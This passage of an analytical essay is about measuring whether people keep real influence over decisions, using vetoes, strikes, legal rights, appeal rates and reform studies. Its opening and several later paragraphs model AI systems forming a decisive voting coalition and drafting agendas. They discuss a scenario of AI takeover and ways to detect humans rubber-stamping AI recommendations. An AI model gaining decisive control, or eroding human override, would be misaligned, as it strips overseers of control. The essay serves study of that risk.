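| 2 humans and 3 AI systems | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

After two AI systems are added, the three humans can still block any loan if they all refuse. Once a third AI system replaces one of the humans, the three AI systems can approve a loan even if both remaining humans refuse. Nine of the ten minimal coalitions still include a human, so an observer who checked only for human involvement would notice little change.

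Agenda control is harder to see, because everyone keeps their vote. In the city with a €40 million bus budget, suppose only the mayor and the council have vetoes. If the council proposes the new budget, it can get its ideal of €55 million. If the mayor proposes it, she can ask for just under €70 million, which the council will accept because it is slightly closer to 55 than 40 is. The two outcomes differ by almost €15 million, although the vetoes are the same. An AI system that drafts the options for a human committee could have the proposer's advantage without having a vote.

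The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This is alarming if the coalition consists of AI systems, since nobody else could then affect any outcome. But a unanimity rule also has a single decisive coalition, which is the whole group, so everyone has a veto. An observer therefore has to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI systems. The systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

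The three metrics show whether a person's agreement is necessary, but not how free that person is to refuse. Suppose an insurer can reject a claim only if an AI system recommends rejection and a human officer signs. The officer belongs to the only decisive coalition and has a veto. But she may have 40 seconds for each claim, see only a summary written by the system, and have to explain every refusal to a manager who counts them. The metrics would score her the same as an officer with an afternoon for each file and a secure job.

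Boudreaux suggests in the interview that observers track how often people override AI recommendations and how much time and space they have to decide. These measures would help fill the gap, though a low rate of overrides could mean that the recommendations are good or that refusing is too difficult or risky. The time available, and what happens to people who refuse, are easier to interpret. Even without outside pressure, people may also lose the ability to refuse. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before consulting an AI model because he worries that he will otherwise accept whatever it gives him.

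### When the status quo is bad

Vetoes protect people from changes for the worse, so they are of little use to people who are already badly off. Residents of a building with a broken lift could have a veto over every proposal their housing board makes and still have a broken lift. Vetoes also let a few people obstruct the rest. As König and Finke (2007) explain, veto player theory predicts that the European Union will keep an existing treaty if even one government prefers it to the new draft.

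The American politician John C. Calhoun made the classic case for minority vetoes in the nineteenth century. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* quotes his proposal to give each interest in society either a voice in making the laws or "a veto on their execution". He wanted to stop any group from using the government to enrich itself at the expense of the others. According to a Liberty Fund essay, Calhoun was also a committed defender of slavery. His scheme would have let slaveholders block a national majority but given no veto to the people they enslaved.

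Tsebelis takes no side on whether vetoes are good, because that depends on the status quo. People who want to keep civil rights will want a system that changes slowly, while people living under apartheid in South Africa needed one that could change quickly. Tsebelis also warns that if a political system cannot produce change, judges and officials may start making policy themselves, or the government or even the regime may fall.

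Defenders of vetoes reply that the benefits of stability usually outweigh its drawbacks. Henisz accepts that checks and balances kept bad policies in place in Germany's labour market and Brazil's public finances, but finds that countries with stronger constraints grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with annual growth 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical method. This is some evidence that investors benefit from vetoes, but it doesn't show whether the people worst served by the status quo also benefit. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* points out that political scientists usually assume governments with more vetoes adapt less well. Veto holders who deal with one another repeatedly might avoid this by giving way on one issue in return for help on the next.

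A better reply is that the objection concerns which vetoes people ought to have, while a measure only has to show who has influence. Slaveholders with a veto would have had robust influence, and an observer should report it. But adding up a country's vetoes would not measure the influence of its people. For each veto, the observer needs to know who holds it, which decisions it covers, and what happens to everyone else when the holder uses it.

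### Strikes and refusals to obey

Some vetoes need no legal permission. An employer cannot run a factory if the workforce stops working. The law does affect what strikers risk, such as dismissal or prosecution, but its protection can be uncertain. A 1948 convention on freedom of association, ratified by 157 of the International Labour Organization's 187 member states, does not mention the word "strike", as the Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* notes. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice concluded by ten votes to four that the convention does protect the right to strike. According to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026), the court did not define the right's exact scope. The opinion is not binding, but CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* credits it with clarifying a decades-long dispute.

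A strike can also change a bad status quo, because it alters what happens if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose workers earn €20 an hour. With a contractual veto over changes in pay, they could stop a cut but could not get a rise that the employer opposed. If they strike, the factory stays closed until the two sides agree. The employer might pay up to €23 to reopen it, and the workers might accept as little as €18 to return, so any wage in between becomes possible. The workers could get a rise, but they could also end up with less than €20.

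This veto depends on how much the employer loses when work stops, so automation could weaken it. It also depends on the workers' ability to organise, since one worker who stops alone may just lose a day's pay. A strike is therefore less secure against a hostile employer than a signature that a court will enforce. But it does not need a court, so it can still work where judges side with the employer.

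Governments also rely on other people's work. A ruler who orders arrests needs police officers, clerks and jailers to carry them out. Any of them may refuse, but one person's refusal is a veto only if nobody else can do the job. Suppose each of five officials has an independent 0.6 probability of refusing an unjust order. If the order needs all five, the chance that at least one refuses and stops it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. If any one of them could carry it out alone, the order is stopped only if all five refuse, and the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

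The officials are equally principled in both cases. The people facing arrest hold neither veto and depend on the consciences of those who do. Their protection is strongest when the ruler needs many officials whose loyalties differ. A ruler who understands this will try to find a few officials who can do the whole job.

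## Whether rights on paper or rights seldom used show real power

An official who refuses to arrest a critic can sometimes cite a constitution that forbids the arrest, even in a country whose government arrests critics every week, because nearly all constitutions promise some freedoms. Taking these promises at face value would overestimate how much influence citizens have. But looking only at how often people use their rights could underestimate it, because a government that expects to lose in court may leave people alone.

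### Which constitutional rights governments respect

*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) examines six political rights in 186 countries, comparing what each constitution guaranteed with how far the government respected the right in practice. Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties were associated with better protection, but rights that people exercise as individuals, such as freedom of expression, were not.

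Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that some rights create organisations with the means and the motive to defend them. A union has members, money and lawyers, and it may not survive if the government ignores the right to unionise. A journalist silenced by the government has as strong a motive but usually far fewer resources, and other citizens may hope that someone else will take up the case. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, the right to unionise helps turn a multitude into a team.

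The comparison cannot fully establish cause and effect, because a country with strong unions is also more likely to write union rights into its constitution. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to address this problem, but researchers cannot assign constitutions at random. The alternative is to study a few countries closely. According to the review *empirical constitutional studies*, that is a worse basis for conclusions about cause, because countries with similar constitutions may treat their citizens very differently.

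Chilton and Versteeg extended the argument in a 2020 book. Linos, in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, welcomes the book as an answer to the rise of populist leaders and the retreat of democratic governments. It is an answer only if organisations can still use their rights under a hostile government. An essay on the blog Summary, Judgment argues that they sometimes can, even without independent courts. Authoritarian leaders often write constitutions that combine sweeping powers for themselves with a liberal bill of rights. Leaders who want to appear to follow their own rules find it hard to ignore an organisation that publicises a violation.

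A union in such a country would keep its influence even under a successor who hated unions. But that influence depends on the ruler wanting to appear lawful, which is also part of the ruler's disposition, so it might not survive a successor who didn't care about appearing lawful.

Judges whom the government cannot punish would make all these rights more valuable. Constitutions try to protect judges in several ways, including declarations that the judiciary is independent, long terms, secure salaries, and rules about who may appoint and remove them. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, re-examined the effect of such rules after some studies had found a close link with independence in practice and others had found none. They found that only the rules on selection and removal make judges more independent, and that these work in combination. Protection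 from dismissal only keeps the president's allies in place if the president can choose all the judges, while judges chosen by others still have reason to avoid displeasing a president who can dismiss them.

A checklist that awarded one point for each protection would therefore mislead. A constitution with a declaration of judicial independence, long terms and secure salaries would score three, and one with sound rules on selection and removal would score two, though only the second would have much effect. Melton and Ginsburg found the effect strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries with checks on the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is particularly useful here because people can least rely on the goodwill of those governments.

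It is hard to tell from judgments alone whether a court is independent, as the political scientist Charles Cameron explains in *Judicial Independence* (2002). Suppose the government and the court both want a law to stand, the opposition wants the court to strike it down, and the law stands. The opposition evidently lacked power in this case, but the government may have directly determined the outcome, the judges may have decided for themselves, or either may have shaped what the other wanted. Only a case in which the government and the court disagree can separate these possibilities, and a government that picks like-minded judges will rarely face one.

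### What people believe about their rights

Practice can also differ from the rules because people do not know they have a right. Many American employers ask workers to sign a non-compete clause, which forbids them to join a competitor for some time after they leave. Some states, such as California, do not enforce these clauses, so a clause would make no difference there if workers responded only to the law.

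In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Workers with non-compete clauses were less likely to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They received as many job offers as other workers, but an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that they turned down about 40 per cent of offers from competitors partly because of the clause. The figure was about the same for workers without a bachelor's degree, few of whom are likely to know any trade secrets.

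Workers' beliefs predicted these refusals much better than the law did. Those who thought their employer would sue and a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Most of that difference disappeared when Starr and colleagues controlled for whether the employer had reminded the worker about the clause. Workers who got a reminder were 39 percentage points more likely to refuse, though employers may send more reminders to the workers they are most willing to sue.

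Workers' beliefs about whether non-competes are enforceable have little to do with their state's law. According to a review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, about 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce non-competes think the clauses are enforceable, and so do about 70 per cent in states that do not. In the study under review, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) conclude that this mistaken belief probably causes workers to pass up better jobs. Telling them what the law says weakens the effect but does not remove it.

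A field experiment has since confirmed that the clauses themselves can stop people from leaving. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two competing finance firms that hire freelance recruiters. The first firm made about 14,000 job offers, randomly assigning contracts with no non-compete, a prominent one on the first page, or one on page seven, where such clauses usually go. It had agreed never to enforce the clause. Half of those who opened the contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The second firm later offered work to everyone who had taken the job. About four weeks after that, the first firm reminded its former recruiters of their obligations, and the second firm then repeated its interest.

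Before the reminder, the clause had no detectable effect on who joined the competitor. After it, 39 per cent of recruiters with no clause had an open contract with the competitor. Signing the prominent clause lowered that share by about 12 percentage points, and signing the one on page seven lowered it by about 20. Recruiters who saw the clause and signed anyway may have been those who doubted that anyone would enforce it. The effects did not differ meaningfully between places where courts enforce non-competes and places where they do not.

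The first firm could reduce the recruiters' mobility whenever it liked by sending one email, so part of their freedom to leave depended on its goodwill. A researcher who had measured mobility before the reminder would have wrongly concluded that they could leave freely. Suppose a worker would gain $3,000 by moving to a competitor, and being sued would cost her $10,000. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a lawsuit, she expects to lose $1,000 by moving, so she stays. If her employer knows this, it can safely ignore her complaints, even if no court in the state would hear its case.

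A worker who knows the law may still find it hard to leave, because most people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Suppose a new job has a 60 per cent chance of making someone €400 a month better off and a 40 per cent chance of making them €400 a month worse off. On average they would gain €80 a month. But if losses count double for them, the move feels worth 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 800, or −€80, and they will stay.

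*Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) uses this point against the assumption that a basic income high enough to prevent poverty would free workers from their employers. People compare what they would have after leaving with their current income, rather than with the poverty line. In Denmark in 2022, a single person who had earned two-thirds of the average wage kept 78 per cent of their net income in the early months of unemployment, and the average across rich countries was 65 per cent. For someone taking home €2,400 a month, 78 per cent is €1,872, a loss of €528. A basic income of €1,200 might keep the same person out of poverty, but they would lose €1,200. The basic income has the advantage of being certain, whereas an official may decide that someone who resigned does not qualify for unemployment benefit. People who fear that decision also expect to lose more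 by leaving.

An observer predicting whether a worker would leave should consider what the worker expects to lose, because that expectation determines whether a threat to leave is credible. What the worker would actually lose matters for deciding what would help. Accurate information can at least partly correct a mistake about the law, but a worker who rightly fears a fall in income needs the fall itself to be smaller.

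### When few people appeal

People may also know about their rights and not use them. As the game of exit and voice showed, they may stay silent either because the power-holder already treats them properly or because they have given up.

Medicare Advantage, an American scheme in which private insurers cover older and disabled people at public expense, shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Doctors must often get the insurer's approval before an expensive treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, but 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

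Appealing takes time and paperwork, so people may do it only when they have a strong case. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be lower than about 80 per cent. The table shows two hypothetical groups of 1,000 refusals that would produce almost exactly the published rates.

| | Everyone with a winning case appeals | People appeal at random |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that an appeal would reverse | 93 | 809 |
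| Appeals | 115 | 115 |
| Successful appeals | 93 (81%) | 93 (81%) |
| Reversible refusals that nobody appeals against | 0 | 716 |

If patients appealed at random, they would have missed about 2.9 million winnable appeals in 2024, and an insurer with no goodwill would have kept the savings from 88.5 per cent of its wrongful refusals. Appeals would restrain that insurer far more if every patient with a winning case appealed, because it would then gain nothing from a wrongful refusal.

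The figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, show some sign of selection. In 2022, people appealed against 1.5 per cent of refusals of certain medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed against 19.6 per cent of refusals and won 26.3 per cent of the appeals. Hospital outpatient services do not fit this pattern, as people appealed against 6.6 per cent of refusals and won only 22.2 per cent of the appeals. Kaiser does not fit it either. It had the lowest appeal rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest success rate, 51 per cent. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its refusals may be unlike those of other insurers.

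A successful appeal may not mean that the refusal was wrong, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. The insurer's incentives matter too. Medicare Advantage patients appeal first to the insurer, and if it upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed against in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47 per cent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, where outside review is not automatic in either case. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their refusals more carefully. If so, a high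 reversal rate is partly a sign that the appeals process works.

The 67 per cent figure for 2025 covers only the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not show that appeals have become less successful since 2024. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so a reader cannot tell whether a given success rate comes from thousands of cases or a handful.

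The European Union's Digital Services Act gives social media users a similar right. A platform that removes a post must explain why and consider any complaint free of charge, and it may not use software alone to decide the complaint. A user still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually for little or nothing. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so outside reviewers see almost none of them.

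A success rate of about half is as ambiguous as one of 80 per cent. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that litigants tend to settle when the result is obvious. This leaves the courts with the uncertain cases, and each side wins roughly half of them, regardless of the law or how people behave outside court. A platform can likewise restore a post once it sees it will lose, and users can drop hopeless complaints. Some reversals also have little to do with the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform does not hand over the disputed content. Because the bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, a user can also win and still not get the post back.

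### Vetoes that presidents do not have to use

A veto can affect a decision without anyone using it, so a low veto rate doesn't necessarily mean that presidents have little power. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Cameron studied the American presidency from 1945 to 1992, when presidents vetoed fewer than three in every hundred public bills.

Suppose a programme receives $20 billion a year, Congress wants to raise this to $30 billion, and the president's ideal is $24 billion. The president prefers anything between $20 billion and $28 billion to the present budget. If Congress knows this, it passes a bill for just under $28 billion and the president signs it. The president's power to veto has kept slightly more than $2 billion out of the budget without being used. If the president had also wanted $30 billion, Congress would have passed that amount and the president would have signed the bill. A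 count of vetoes would be zero in both cases, even though the veto power changed the budget in the first.

Vetoes happen mostly when Congress misjudges what the president will accept. If Congress thought this president's ideal was 26, it would pass a bill at 30 and expect the president to sign it. The president would veto the bill, because the existing policy of 20 is closer than 30 to the president's actual ideal of 24. A warning could prevent this, but Congress cannot believe every warning, since a president who would accept 30 might also threaten a veto to get less.

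Cameron found that vetoes were much more common on important bills when the opposing party controlled Congress. Threats usually brought concessions, and presidents then usually signed the bills. Counting threats as well as vetoes therefore measures a president's influence better, but it still misses the concessions Congress makes before any threat. To find those, a researcher has to estimate what Congress would have passed if the president had no veto. Statistics on appeals have the same gap, because they don't include cases where an insurer approves a treatment to avoid losing an appeal.

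### Finding out what silence means

The simplest way to interpret a low appeal rate is to review a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. If patients in Medicare Advantage appeal whenever they have a winning case, reviewers should find hardly any mistakes among the refusals that patients did not appeal. If patients appeal at random, reviewers should find mistakes in about 80 per cent of those refusals.

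In a study of this kind published in 2022, the health department's inspector general reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. In 13 per cent of cases, the insurer had wrongly refused a request that met Medicare's coverage rules. The success rate on appeal was much higher, above 80 per cent in 2019 according to KFF, so the refusals people appealed against were far from typical. But people appealed against only 7.5 per cent of refusals that year, so appeals reversed little more than 6 per cent of all refusals. If the two sets of figures are comparable, about half of the wrongful refusals stood. The true share may be higher, because some successful appeals probably corrected missing paperwork rather than a wrongful refusal.

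A sample can show that people don't appeal cases they could win, but not why. To find out why, researchers could make appealing easier for some people, chosen at random. Suppose they take 10,000 refusals and send half of the patients a completed appeal form that needs only a signature. At the 2024 rates, 575 people in the other half would appeal and 464 would succeed.

| | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of the extra appeals |
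|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 575 | 464 | – |
| Form sent, if effort had put off people with good cases | 1,575 | 1,214 | 75% |
| Form sent, if people with good cases were already appealing | 1,575 | 514 | 5% |

The overall success rate would fall in both cases, to 77 or 33 per cent, so the test is how many of the extra appeals succeed. If 75 per cent do, the effort of appealing had stopped people who were in the right. The experiment would provide no information about patients who got the form and still did not appeal, perhaps because they were too ill or feared annoying the insurer.

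A longer version could test whether the threat of an appeal restrains insurers. Researchers would send the forms to all patients in some randomly chosen regions and tell the insurers in advance. If insurers then refused fewer sound requests in those regions than elsewhere, they would be responding to that threat. This would be better evidence of robust influence than any success rate, because the same insurers, with the same attitude towards patients, would be treating people differently depending on how easily they could appeal.

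If human reviewers rarely override AI decisions, that is ambiguous in the same way. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, suggests detecting rubber-stamping by sending reviewers examples they should flag and checking whether they do.

Suppose the insurance officer who has 40 seconds for each claim overrides 2 per cent of the system's recommendations, and the insurer mixes 60 wrongful rejections into her cases. If she stops 57 of them (95 per cent), her low override rate probably means that the system makes few mistakes. If she stops 12 (20 per cent), she may be catching only a fifth of the real errors, and the system may be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that all her overrides are correct and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The planted cases must therefore look like real ones. Someone must also cancel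 any planted rejection she approves before it affects a claimant.

A comment on the post points out that such tests will mostly contain the kinds of mistake their designers expect and can easily produce. They also leave out the pressures on an institution, which may respond slowly to an error a reviewer has correctly identified, or not respond at all because it fears liability. An observer should therefore follow each planted case after the officer flags it, to see whether anyone acts on her refusal. Planting both wrongful payments and wrongful rejections would also help. If she stops 90 per cent of the payments the insurer should not make but only 20 per cent of the rejections that wrong a claimant, either the wrongful rejections are harder to spot or she has learned which mistakes her employer wants her to find.

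## What happened when exit rights, channels or leaders changed

A review of past refusals can show how well an appeals process works under the people now running it, but not how they would behave without the process or how their successors would behave with it. To find that out, researchers need a change in either the rules or the power-holders. They can use a reform study when people gain or lose a way to leave, object or vote while the power-holders stay in place, and a succession study when the power-holder changes under the same rules.

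A reform study can find better treatment only where power-holders had room to improve. Suppose 100 employers have each cancelled an engineer's bonus. All of them need their engineers, but only 40 are kind enough to restore the bonus on request, and the other 60 are indifferent. If the engineers gain a credible way to leave, then in the game of exit and voice the number of restored bonuses rises from 40 to 100. A researcher would report an effect of 60 percentage points, but all 100 engineers now have robust influence, because the 40 with kind employers would keep their bonuses even if those employers became indifferent. So a reform that doesn't change how people are treated may be useless, or it may protect them if power-holders later become indifferent.

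### Divorce without a spouse's consent

Before 1970, most American states would not grant a divorce unless one spouse proved fault, such as violence, or both agreed. An unhappy wife could walk out, but without a divorce she could not remarry or take a share of the couple's assets. In effect, her husband had a veto over her exit. Most states then introduced unilateral divorce, which either spouse can obtain without the other's consent.

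Economists disagree about whether the reform should affect marriages that continue. If a couple share all their aims, they have nothing to bargain over. If they do bargain, they may use threats that divorce law doesn't change, such as making the other sleep on the couch. The reform should improve the treatment of people who stay only if each spouse's bargaining power depends on what they could get by leaving.

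*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which adopted unilateral divorce at different times, with 14 states that already had it or never adopted it.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the reform | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide among women | Down 8 to 10 per cent on average over 20 years, and 16 to 19 per cent in the long run | The estimate becomes too imprecise to rule out zero if each state has its own trend |
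| Suicide among men | No detectable change | The data cannot rule out a moderately large rise or fall |
| Husbands' violence against wives | Down 4.3 percentage points, where the average rate was 11.7 per cent | There were only two surveys, and most states had changed their laws before the first |
| Women killed by their husbands | Down about 10 per cent | The fall may have begun before the reform |
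| Men killed by their wives | Unclear | Another researcher, Thomas Dee, found a large increase in data for 1968 to 1978 |

The suicide result for women is the most convincing. Before the reforms, women's suicide rates were not falling faster in the states that later reformed than in the others. Most of the fall after the reforms was among women aged 25 to 65, and there was none among teenagers. Surveys of 2,102 households in 1976 and 3,874 in 1985 found that violence against wives fell slightly in the reforming states and rose in the others.

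The surveys included only couples who lived together, so separations among violent couples could have lowered the rate, but they probably don't explain the whole fall. Suppose 12 couples in every 100 are violent. For separations alone to lower the rate by 4.3 points, almost five of those 12 would have to separate, and no other couples. But the share of the population who were married fell by only 1 or 2 per cent in the decade after a reform. If two couples had separated, both of them violent, the rate would have fallen by 1.8 points. Remarriages may hide some separations from these figures, but many wives who stayed seem to have gained too.

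The timing also suggests that the reform did more than end bad marriages. The rise in divorce faded within a decade, while the reduction in women's suicide kept growing. Stevenson and Wolfers point out that people may also have chosen their partners better under the new law. That would still be a benefit of exit, but it would come from who married whom rather than from how spouses bargained.

### Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates

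Until 2011, migrants in the United Arab Emirates needed their employer's written permission to move to another firm, even after their contract had expired. The government then dropped this requirement for workers whose contracts had ended, so any employer could renew their visas. Like the divorce reforms, the change removed the power-holder's veto over exit.

*Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) found that migrants already in the country earned more after the reform. More of them changed employers, but firms also kept more of their workers. This was possible because fewer migrants left the country. Suppose that before the reform, of every 100 workers whose contracts ended, 60 renewed, 5 moved to another local firm and 35 went home. If 68 renewed, 12 moved and 20 went home after the reform, both renewals and moves would have increased.

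Higher retention is good evidence that workers who stayed also gained. If only those who moved had got better pay, firms should have lost staff. It seems that many firms had to offer more to keep workers, and that some who would otherwise have gone home accepted.

New migrants did worse because firms wanted fewer of them and paid them less. Suppose a worker produces 100 a month and earns 60, and recruiting her costs the firm the equivalent of 70. If the firm can keep her on the same pay for two contracts of equal length, it makes 40 on each, or 80 in total, which more than covers the cost of recruiting her. If it has to pay her 80 in the second contract to stop her leaving, it makes only 60, so it will stop recruiting unless it can cut her first wage to 50 or less.

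These losses matter because a job in the Emirates is worth a lot to applicants. *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, by Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, reports a later experiment that randomly assigned job offers among several thousand Indian applicants. Those who received an offer earned 30 per cent more. The 2011 reform gave new recruits no right to change employers until their first contract ended. An observer should therefore report influence separately for migrants who have finished a contract and those who have not.

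### Taking English councils to court

Judicial review is the main way to challenge the lawfulness of a public authority's actions in England and Wales. If a challenge succeeds, the authority usually has to make its decision again. The court does not normally award compensation, so an authority that loses may face little more than legal fees and some embarrassment.

Platt, Sunkin and Calvo's *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (2009) examined whether judicial review challenges improve local services. It followed 149 English local authorities from 2002 to 2005, using the government's zero-to-four-star ratings. The average authority faced five challenges a year, though one faced 103 in 2002. Authorities with more challenges had lower ratings. But among authorities with the same number of challenges, those that had just seen an increase had higher ratings. Platt and colleagues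 cautiously interpret this as a sign that a sudden increase in litigation shocks authorities into improving.

The coefficients support a less hopeful interpretation. Each challenge this year lowers an authority's underlying score by 0.0508. Assuming the paper measures change from the previous year, each additional challenge compared with last year raises the score by 0.0316.

| Challenges last year | Challenges this year | Combined contribution to the score |
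|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 15 | 15 | −0.76 |

An authority whose challenges rose from 5 to 15 does better than one that had 15 in both years, but it may have been better run all along, since it had fewer challenges in the first year. It does worse than an authority that stayed at 5. The figures therefore suggest that people challenge worse authorities more often, which would make challenges a useful sign of poor service, but they do not show that litigation improves services.

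Platt and colleagues also interviewed 42 people, mostly council officials, to find out why councils respond to judgments that carry so little penalty. They conclude that officials care about obeying the law and treating individuals fairly, and often welcome a clear ruling. These attitudes are good reasons to expect present officials to comply, but a council that cared about neither the law nor fair treatment would have less reason to do so.

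Even willing councils may be unable to do what a court requires. In 2003 a court held that the London borough of Hillingdon owed continuing support to young asylum seekers it had looked after as children, until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in education. Councils depended on central government for the money and said there was not enough. Many put the young people in the correct legal category without giving them much more help. But the judgment gave councils a reason to lobby for more funding, so its main effect may have been on central government rather than on the council in court.

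### Two experiments in Ugandan clinics

Researchers can assign a channel at random if it is local enough. In 2004 Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began an experiment with health clinics in rural Uganda. Villagers in some areas received information about how their clinic was performing, met to discuss it, and agreed a plan with the staff. *Power to the People*, published in 2009, reported that clinic staff in those areas provided better care, more people came, and fewer young children died.

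Later work supported parts of this. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) reanalysed the data in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* and confirmed that the programme had changed how staff behaved and how much people used the clinics. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that the gains lasted. They also tested a cheaper version that encouraged villagers to participate without giving them information about staff performance, and it had no effect.

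However, the original programme had reached only 25 clinics. Bailey and Mujune (2021), in *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, call the experiment under-powered, meaning too small to detect effects reliably. When a small experiment produces a statistically significant result, the estimated effect is often too large.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a programme closely modelled on the original in 187 health centres and 7,288 households. About 100 people attended the average village meeting, and facilitators returned every six months to check progress. After 20 months, villagers were not monitoring staff or using the centres more, their health had not improved, and child deaths had not fallen. The quality of care and patients' satisfaction improved, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Centres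 in the programme were also about 6 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs.

Raffler and colleagues think the staff were responding to the programme itself rather than to pressure from villagers. Villagers had no obvious way to punish a nurse who ignored them, and the nurse could plausibly blame the government for missing drugs and low pay. The effect on the quality of care was almost twice as large where local government officials, who do have authority over health workers, attended the meetings. But the officials were not assigned to meetings at random, so the places they visited may have differed in other ways.

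Uganda's death rate for children under five had also fallen between the two experiments, from 117 per 1,000 births when the first began to 59 when the second did. In the later study, deaths did fall in the areas where child mortality was highest. A programme may save lives in such places by persuading sick people to visit a clinic, even if the staff feel no pressure. Raffler and colleagues compared their experiment with similar ones in Indonesia, Tanzania, India and Sierra Leone, and only the first Ugandan experiment had found an increase in pressure from citizens.

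Both Ugandan programmes met part of the earlier checklist for contestation. They gave villagers notice of a problem and some help with organising, but no independent reviewer or power to reverse a decision. The later experiment is therefore strong evidence that information and meetings are not enough in such conditions, but it provides little evidence about channels that can force a power-holder to act differently.

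### Worker seats on German company boards

German law gives workers in many companies some of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. Until 1994, stock corporations had to reserve a third of these seats for workers. A reform then kept the requirement for older corporations but removed it for those founded after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Companies founded a few months apart therefore had different boards for years afterwards.

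*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) measured the effect of worker seats by comparing wages in companies founded shortly before and after this cut-off. It used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check for other differences. The seats had no detectable effect on wages or on labour's share of revenue. Jäger and Schoefer later wrote in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026) that the data rule out a wage gain of more than about 4 per cent. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar workers without a union.

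Workers with a third of the board seats cannot veto a decision. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers have half the seats, but shareholders break ties. Jäger and Schoefer give this lack of formal authority as one explanation for the small effects. They also note that many European workers already have an informal say, and that unions and labour law may deal with the problems that board seats would address.

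Owners' behaviour fits the view that workers' board seats give them little power. Jäger and Schoefer find no sign that companies stay just below the size at which the law requires these seats, as they might if worker representatives could take much from shareholders. German companies with worker seats also have, if anything, slightly more capital than those without, although economists had predicted that owners would invest less because workers would seize the returns.

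Seats that don't give workers control may still help them share information with managers. In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and left each firm to negotiate the form with its workers. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. This suggests that managers sometimes respond because workers tell them something useful. That kind of influence depends on managers wanting the information, though a manager who cares only about profit may want it as much as a kind one.

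None of this shows whether a veto works. German works councils, which employees elect at individual workplaces, come closer to having a veto because managers need their agreement on some decisions, including working hours and leave schedules, but the 1994 reform did not change those rights.

### When leaders die in office

The studies so far examined changes in what people could do. Studies of leadership succession can rarely use elections or coups, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, and any recovery that follows may have nothing to do with the new leader.

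Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random with respect to the economy. They excluded assassinations, which can have political or economic causes. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000 in countries with enough data on growth.

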